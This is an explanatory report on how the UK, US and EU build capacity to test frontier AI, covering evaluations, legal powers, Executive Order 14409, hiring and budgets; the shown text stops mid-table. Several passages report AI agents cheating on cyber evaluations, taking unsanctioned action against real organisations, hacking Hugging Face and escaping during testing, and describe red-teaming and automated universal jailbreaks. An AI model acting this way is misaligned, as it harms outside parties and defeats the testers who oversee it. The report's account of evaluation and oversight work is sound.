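# Building government capacity to test frontier AI and defend against its risks

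## What government testing of frontier AI is and who does it

In government testing of frontier AI, public bodies examine AI models for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and weak protections against misuse, often before the public can use them. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier a year ago may no longer do so. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models and run their own tests before release. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical teams to test the models as well.

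The best documented of these teams are in the UK and the US. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the UK institute") is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart ("the US centre") is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Now on its third name, it is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The two bodies' work overlaps. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes tests covering cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, protections against misuse, and influence on people. NIST's official description of the US centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists a narrower core of cybersecurity, biosecurity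 and chemical weapons, plus assessments of foreign models.

### From a request to a finding

*Pre-deployment testing* is testing a model before its developer releases it. No British law requires developers to submit their models to the UK's AI Security Institute for this testing. When a developer chooses to do so, the two sides agree on what the testers may see and for how long. The institute had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its running index of posts. The US centre, CAISI, also relies on voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

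Testers first run a *capability evaluation*, which measures what a model can do when they try to draw out its full ability. That ability may be well beyond what an ordinary customer sees. In cyber security, they might start with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. They then turn the model into an *agent* by giving it software tools and a goal, and letting it take many steps towards the goal without a person directing each one.

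The agent may then face a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which it attempts a multi-step attack. For example, it might have to break in, steal a password, move to a second machine and find the target data. The range tests whether a model can combine these steps, since it can be capable of each one separately and still fail at the full sequence. The range is also meant to keep the attack away from real systems. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

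Other testers attack the *safeguards*, meaning the training, filters and account checks that a developer uses to stop misuse of a model. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. A red team might, for example, look for wordings that get a model to answer a question about toxins that it would normally refuse. Some attacks, called "universal jailbreaks", work across many requests. In February 2026 the UK institute described an automated technique for generating them against the best-defended systems.

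The capability evaluation indicates how much harm a misuser could do if the safeguards failed, while the red-teaming indicates how hard it is to make them fail. It helps to keep the two results separate, because a very capable model with strong safeguards and a weak model with none might get the same overall "safety score", and the people deciding what to do about them would need to tell them apart.

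Testers also have to check that scores reflect what an agent can actually do. In July 2026 the UK institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent can get a high score by reaching the answer in a way the test's author didn't intend, so testers read the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did. Scores can also be too low, because evaluators usually cap the computation an agent may use on a task. The institute found that raising the cap changes the measured capability.

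In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. Because the network was simulated, the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 could break into a particular bank. It also doesn't settle whether OpenAI should sell the model. The institute shares its findings with the developer, which can use them to strengthen the safeguards, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

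An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, so a government can test it without asking the developer. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and the US centre assessed it. The following month, the British and American testers published a joint assessment of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

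### What a state can add

Although developers know their own models better than any outsider does, one reason for a government to test them again is that developers have a financial interest in the results. The company that tests a model also earns revenue from releasing it, and its competitors are about to release theirs. A government tester does not earn revenue from the release.

A public body can also put rival companies' models through the same tests and publish the comparison. In July 2026 the UK institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is useful for planning defences because it roughly estimates how soon an ability found in a closed model, which its developer can switch off, will appear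 in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after release.

Private evaluators can do some of this too, but they are less likely to have classified knowledge of threats. Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires knowing which steps are hard. Many of the people who know this from real weapons programmes or real attacks work for the state and cannot discuss it with a company. NIST has therefore given the US centre the task of developing test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations, so any classified testing has to happen elsewhere in government. The UK's AI Security Institute says it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the defence science agencies.

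The same contacts let testers talk directly to the people who defend public systems. If agents become able to find a certain kind of software flaw, testers can tell the staff who run government networks before the model goes on sale. The results can also inform general advice. In October 2026 the US centre joined the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, in publishing guidance on how organisations should prepare for and manage AI-related incidents.

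Government testers have nothing to sell, but they can still be subject to political influence. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the Trump administration planned to have three senior officials of the US centre report to White House officials. Critics in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) worried that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre is also not neutral about the American industry as a whole, since its official tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

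### Names and dates

The first government body for testing frontier AI began in 2023 as a UK government taskforce on the most advanced models, which became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

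The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, and by the end of that year they had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In documents from that period, "AISI" can mean either institute.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The new name dropped the word "safety". Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but promised that the centre would still ensure that commercial systems remained secure. Testing continued under the new name, including joint work with the UK.

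The third name dates from autumn 2026. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that on 29 September President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last changed on 30 September. Reuters was calling the centre CAISSI by 12 October, so the renaming almost certainly happened between 29 September and that date. In official American usage "SI" now means AI, so the new name does not mean that the centre works only on machines cleverer than people.

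Other countries followed the first two. Japan launched an AI safety institute in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre that May. South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November 2024. Unlike these institutes, the European Commission's AI Office, also created in 2024, enforces the EU's AI law. Australia announced an institute in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had an agreement with the UK institute to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods.

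### Measuring, regulating and protecting

When people say that a government "tests AI for safety", they may mean any of three jobs. The first is measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The second is regulating the model's developer by setting and enforcing rules. The third is protecting the public from the risks that the measurement reveals, for instance by repairing vulnerable software or warning power grid operators.

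In car safety, one agency can both test and regulate. ABC News gave the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars with crash-test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards. The UK institute and the US centre test AI but don't regulate it. British regulators are separate from the institute and look at how people use AI in particular settings. In the US, Lutnick said of AI models in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

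In the same remarks Lutnick said that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" A measuring body cannot really answer that. Testers can establish that an agent is able to complete a simulated attack, but if it fails, they learn only that it failed with the tools and time it was given, and a better-equipped attacker might do more with it. Even with a perfect measurement, a regulator or minister would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, or the company would if neither has that power.

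Protection is a separate task from testing, and most of it happens outside the testing body. For example, the executive order on AI and cyber security that Trump signed in June 2026 makes it federal policy to harden government and private computer systems against outside threats, and gives the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to start prioritising cyber defence (Federal Register, 2026). According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order also encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Operators such as water companies are not expected to evaluate the models' capabilities, so their early access is presumably meant to help them prepare their defences.

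A government can do one of these jobs well and neglect the others. Accurately measuring a model's hacking ability does not protect a hospital if nobody warns it, or if it cannot afford to replace its old software. A hospital can also fix known flaws without waiting for a new model to be tested. Anyone judging the UK institute or the US centre should mainly ask whether its measurements are sound and reach people who can act on them. It makes less sense to blame either body for a release it had no power to stop.

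The speed at which frontier models improve makes all three jobs difficult. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks these models can complete on their own in one of its test suites had been doubling every few months. Public bodies usually need longer than that to hire a specialist, buy equipment or decide on a policy.

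## Choosing legal powers and a place in government

A government that sets up a testing body must decide what the testers can demand from developers and which part of government they answer to. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body with no power to compel anyone. The US testing centre belongs to a standards agency and relies on voluntary agreements. Since June 2026 the US has also planned a classified process, led by security agencies, for models with strong hacking abilities. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, and since August 2026 it has had the legal power to demand information and model access.

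### Testing by consent

A research body is the quickest of the four to create, because ministers can set one up without passing a law. It may also learn more from developers, whose engineers have less reason to hide a weakness from testers who cannot fine them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, attributes the UK institute's work so far to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent.

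The same MPs warned that cooperation guarantees very little. A developer can withhold a model from the institute before release or keep quiet about an incident, and no one is required to act if the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. In 2024 Computer Weekly wrote that another committee was concerned by reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit. British access to models was in dispute again in September 2026.

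The American centre has the same weakness. One clear attraction of putting testers in a standards agency is that companies and private laboratories can adopt their methods. But the centre's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

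The centre also has no law establishing it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would mainly make it harder for a later administration to close the centre or change its job, but would not by itself give the centre power over developers.

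### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside them. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process has five steps:

1. **The benchmark.** The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department.
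2. **The designation.** The three departments also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. **The enquiry.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the designation.
4. **The preview.** If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
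5. **The partners.** The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

The order is slightly unclear about whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or both. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reads it as giving the director the final word.

The preview period ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, though press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The public launch may come later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply with the order. The order also rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

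An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that 30 days would be enough. Testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is, and repairs take time even when they agree. The order also makes no provision for a test that is unfinished on day 30, and since the scheme is voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead. The Congressional Research Service added that a major developer might decline to take part and that the order provided no new money.

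In practice, developers may have less freedom to refuse than the text suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, when the classified testing process could not yet have been ready, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both models offline, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

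Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that this amounts to "soft compliance". She said a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. If she is right, the American scheme loses much of the appeal of a voluntary design, because developers face pressure to comply without the published rules that would normally come with a legal duty.

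### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers take part. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has also kept the framework from the public, although it is not classified, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

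The next day, representatives of more than ten companies met the National Cyber Director's office to go through the framework. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, 高 wrote, so the word "final" may have been premature. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released the framework's text.

The most important known detail is that the policy would cover the top closed models from American developers but exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). There is a case for the exemption, since the government can download open-weight models without asking. But a preview is meant to give defenders a head start, and they get none from a model that the government first sees on the day of its release. If open-weight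 models keep trailing closed ones by several months, some will eventually reach the threshold that officials set in 2026.

Publishing the threshold could show foreign governments which abilities worry American officials, and it might tempt developers to train a model to score just below the line. These are understandable reasons to classify the threshold, but they don't explain why the unclassified part has to stay private. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan objects that the large companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not.

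### The EU's legal powers

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, does not depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies building the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks from those models. These duties began in August 2025. The powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the office's powers in the order it would probably use them. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the office require documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. Article 93 lets the office require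 changes and, in the extreme case, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the office has used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported more than 30 recipients but dated the requests to 1 September.

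The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. None of these accounts mentions a compulsory evaluation, an order to change a model or a fine. The European Commission still calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice".

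The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. A government drafting a similar law could avoid this gap by extending its powers to models that a developer uses internally and has not yet sold.

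A regulator also needs staff to use its legal powers. In July 2026 the office had 38 staff working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A regulator may also need to be willing to act under political pressure. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay a "very big price".

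Even so, the EU's AI Act covers developers that would rather not cooperate. Meta, for example, has not signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, but the Act still applies to it. Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information than signatories.

### Independence from the White House

A testing body can be independent of the companies it tests and still depend heavily on politicians. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff of the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

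Nobody in the story identifies any finding that the White House altered. The arrangement also doesn't easily explain why the centre stopped publishing its reports, because Congress was already asking about that in August. The centre was never strictly independent of the president, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints.

The informality is more worrying. When a testing body reports through official channels, Congress can ask who received a result and what they did with it, but informal conversations leave less of a record. A tester who expects a call from the White House might also soften a conclusion before anyone asks for it, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

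Still, the hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre influence and money is worth taking seriously. Even a careful evaluation has little value if no senior official reads it, and Executive Order 14409 gives the centre's parent agency only a consultative role. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The UK institute has shown that a testing body can be close to ministers and well funded without informal reporting lines. It sits openly inside government, and the minister for AI attends cabinet. If the White House wants the US centre to have more influence, it could give the centre a formal role in the order's testing process and ask Congress for a larger budget. It could also let the centre publish its methods and findings on a fixed schedule, so that outsiders would notice a missing report.

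### The NSA and the case for outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticized the NSA's role in the classified process, objecting that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu argued that without an outside check, nobody with the relevant expertise could catch mistakes.

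The criticism is slightly too strong, because three departments develop the benchmark together and the director has to consult several other officials. But all of them work for the same president, and none of them has a veto. The NSA is also an unusual choice of evaluator. It knows better than almost anyone what a skilled attacker can do, which is a good reason to involve it, but its work includes breaking into foreign networks, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

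Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profits that work for the government under long-term contracts. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers whose models they would assess. The security agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because companies currently cannot tell whether they qualify.

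Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would need time and money. Even a week's delay would matter in a window of at most 30 days. To avoid this, the assessors could check the benchmark in advance and review a sample of the NSA's decisions afterwards. A harder problem is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors these centres, so the arrangement would protect the process from the developers' influence better than from the government's.

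A more ambitious plan would cover private auditors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to developers. At present, a company that wants an outside assessment chooses its own assessor, who therefore has a reason to keep the client happy. The clearinghouse would remove that choice, but only for developers that took part, because paying the fee would be optional. It would also be a federal body, and Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

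### Should testing be compulsory?

Britain is debating this now. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

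In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed with a list of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. These included having no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that a British law would do little to slow frontier development, which is concentrated in the US and China, but might lead developers to withhold models that Britain needs to defend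 itself.

Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. If a foreign developer refused to hand over a model, Britain's main sanctions would be to fine the company's British business or block the model from the British market, and a block would also hurt British users. The EU can take that risk more easily because its market is much larger. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed its code of practice, but no company has yet refused the AI Office access, so the consequences of refusing are untested.

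His argument is much stronger against a law that slows or blocks releases than against one that only requires access for testing. The leading developers already let the UK institute test some of their models, so requiring this would add fairly little burden. The requirement would matter most when a developer wanted to skip the test, perhaps because a competitor was about to launch. According to 高, Anthropic even supports mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous releases, at least in the US. Google prefers an independent body to verify voluntary audits.

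As an alternative, the British government wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. This would answer Reynolds's objection, because a developer could not avoid shared rules by leaving one country. But the talks could take years or fail, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of acting before they end.

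A narrow law would be a reasonable use of that option. It could require developers to give the UK institute access before release and to report serious incidents, while leaving the power to halt a model for later. Parliament could then see whether developers stay away without risking the country's access to AI. The institute already has testers who could use the new power as soon as it took effect. A government without such a team would do better to build one first, using access that developers agree to give, because a legal right to examine models is of little use without people who know how to do it.

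## Budgets, hiring and sharing work between countries

A government that wants to test frontier models has to compete with AI companies for staff, and it usually pays less. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a technical staff of more than 100, partly by getting exemptions from civil service hiring rules. The US centre has a much smaller budget and has had no permanent director since July 2026. Most other countries' institutes are newer than these two, and they save effort by sharing methods.

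### The people a testing body needs

Machine-learning researchers design the tests and try to draw out a model's full ability. They need some knowledge of how companies build the models, since poor instructions or too little computing power can make a capable agent fail. In a 2025 advert for a research post, AISI asked for knowledge of the architecture and training of frontier models, experience of evaluations and the ability to write code efficiently.

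A testing body needs cyber operators, people who have attacked or defended real computer networks, to build realistic cyber ranges and judge whether a simulated attack would work outside them. Biologists and chemists do a similar job for weapons risks. Someone who has worked in a laboratory is more likely than a programmer to notice that a model's advice on growing a virus leaves out the hardest step.

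Platform engineers build and run the computer systems used for testing, and have to keep many agents running at once without letting any of them escape the test environment. Security staff protect the unreleased models and the test results, which would be valuable to a rival company or a foreign intelligence service. Developers may stop sharing their models with a body that cannot keep those models secure.

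Some posts need two of these skills together. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed a senior software engineer for the chemistry and biology team. The institute was also hiring people to work on controlling agents and on forensics, which presumably means reconstructing what an agent did.

### Pay, speed and security clearance

Civil service pay mostly follows rank, and even the highest salaries are modest by the AI industry's standards. In June 2026 AISI advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500 a year. The most senior official at its parent department, DSIT, had a full-year salary of £170,000 to £175,000, according to the department's annual report for 2025 to 2026 (DSIT, 2026). A researcher who manages nobody would normally earn much less than either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit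 the institute with attracting top technical people even though it pays less than the private sector.

British law also requires the civil service to hire on merit after a fair and open competition. The rule guards against favouritism, but competitions take time. The specialists the institute wants are used to going from application to onboarding in one week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring.

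Security clearance can take longer still, and a higher salary doesn't shorten the wait. According to AISI's *Careers* page, counter-terrorism checks and standard security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest clearance, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. A specialist who moves to London from California may therefore have to wait years before working on the most sensitive tests. Some of the institute's jobs need no vetting, so new arrivals can start in those.

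### How the UK changed its hiring rules

In 2024 the institute took its hiring problem to the Civil Service Commission, which can exempt appointments from open competition under a 2010 law when the needs of the civil service justify it. The department argued that the team had to start work urgently and that the rest of government lacked the necessary skills.

The Commission then tried out "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without open competition if the type of role and the hiring process met agreed conditions. One condition was that candidates pass both technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how the institute used the approvals and later raised the number of exceptions the department could make. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

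Hiring without an open competition is faster, but good candidates may never hear about a job, and managers may hire people they already know. The Commission requires regular reports from the institute and publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above, so most researchers are probably missing from the list.

The Commission's account has no figures on how many people the institute hired this way or how much time this saved. The best evidence that the approach worked is the institute's growth. According to AISI's *Blog*, 23 new researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024, and the technical team passed 30 in May 2024. DSIT put the team at more than 100 in July 2026. The exemptions don't explain all of this growth, because money and other factors also helped. Hiring also still looks slow by industry standards, since technical applicants go through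 one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews.

AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. It also placed the research post it advertised in 2025 outside the government's standard pay framework for digital jobs, because the work required such specialised expertise. For technical roles, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while other staff must meet the usual civil service rules.

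The institute takes on some people as consultants and others on *secondment*, meaning on loan from another organisation. Its parent department, DSIT, was hosting 186 people on loan at the end of March 2026, 127 of them on longer-term loans, but does not break the figure down by team. Secondments suit a biologist from a university or a cyber operator from an intelligence agency, who can help for a year without giving up a permanent job. Borrowing from an AI company is riskier, because the employee might test a model made by their own employer or its competitor and then go back. A testing body could keep such people away from those evaluations, but it would then lose some of the expertise it borrowed them for.

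The institute can also offer researchers benefits other than pay. Its researchers see unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single company could arrange. They can publish their work and do not have to worry about products.

### Turnover at the US centre

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US centre, then called CAISI. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article on the AI policy news site Transformer, attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

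Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of the centre. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the centre still didn't have one. Raman had therefore been running both NIST and the centre for more than three months.

In an August letter from the Democrats on the House committee on competition with China, Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He argued that the lack of a leader was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan had assigned it that work.

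However, the vacancy cannot have caused the trouble with publication. In June, when Fall was still in charge, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The centre and the UK institute did publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so the ban had at least one exception.

Two sources told Transformer that the centre kept evaluating models and doing research through the changes, and its staff included Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government's order took them offline, but its results had little influence on that decision. The lack of a settled leader probably hurts most here, because engineers can run tests without a director, but someone senior has to get the results to the people making the decision and argue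 for a bigger budget.

Transformer also pointed out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies choose which findings to mention and the UK team is much larger.

The removal of Burns may have a longer effect on hiring. Only a few companies build frontier models, so many of the best candidates have worked for one of them. If someone can lose the job within a week over a political quarrel with a former employer, others will hesitate to apply. The UK's AISI has recruited freely from the same companies, and its *About* page lists leaders who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

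The UK institute also changed leaders in 2026. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving is no longer its chief scientist. An interim director had been in charge, but by November the institute had two directors, who signed de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute kept publishing throughout the autumn, so a change of leaders does not have to interrupt a testing body's work.

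### Reconciling the budget figures

The UK government has set aside £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to DSIT, an average of £60 million a year. The institute gives a figure of £66 million a year. Neither source explains the difference, which might come from money outside the department's research budget.

In October 2026 the finance ministry promised another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the same four years, it would raise the average from £60 million to £90 million a year.

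Two published comparisons with the US centre seem to conflict. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer had written in July that the UK institute had almost six times the centre's funding. They differ mainly because Transformer included part of a loan. The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress and has a two-year loan of $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for improving federal technology. Transformer counted half of the loan and arrived at about $15 million for this year.

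The two British figures explain the rest. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the UK institute has the following multiples of the US centre's money:

| | UK at £60m ($80m) | UK at £66m ($89m) |
|---|---|---|
| US at $10m | 8.0 times | 8.9 times |
| US at $15m | 5.4 times | 5.9 times |

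The Associated Press ratio matches the top left of the table, and Transformer's matches the bottom right. Neither outlet explained its calculation, but if they used those figures, both ratios can be correct. The $10 million figure is better for judging how many permanent staff the centre can afford, because the loan runs out, while $15 million is a fairer measure of what it can spend this year. Both ratios may already be too low. If the UK institute's budget does average £90 million, it will have about 12 times what Congress gives the centre.

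Headcounts are harder to compare. Transformer wrote that the UK institute had more than three times the centre's staff. That would put the centre at about 30 people if Transformer counted only the institute's 100 or so technical staff, and possibly somewhat more if it also counted policy and operations staff.

The UK institute has six times the money and three times the staff, so it spends roughly twice as much per person. Higher salaries may not explain the whole difference, because some of the money goes to outside researchers, for whom the institute has raised more than £15 million in grants, and some presumably goes on computing. The institute's budget may also not include the value of its priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

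The House bill to write the centre into law might narrow the gap a little by raising its funding to $20 million, the most that a spending ceiling allows. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let the centre do much the same work "a little bit better". A broader draft bill would have authorised $100 million, but it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

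### What $10 million buys

In the table below, the centre spends its whole annual appropriation on staff. The costs are illustrative assumptions and do not come from the centre's accounts. They include salary, pension, payroll taxes and office space.

| Role | People | Assumed yearly cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 12 | $350,000 | $4.2m |
| Cyber operators | 6 | $300,000 | $1.8m |
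| Biologists and chemists | 4 | $250,000 | $1.0m |
| Platform engineers | 5 | $300,000 | $1.5m |
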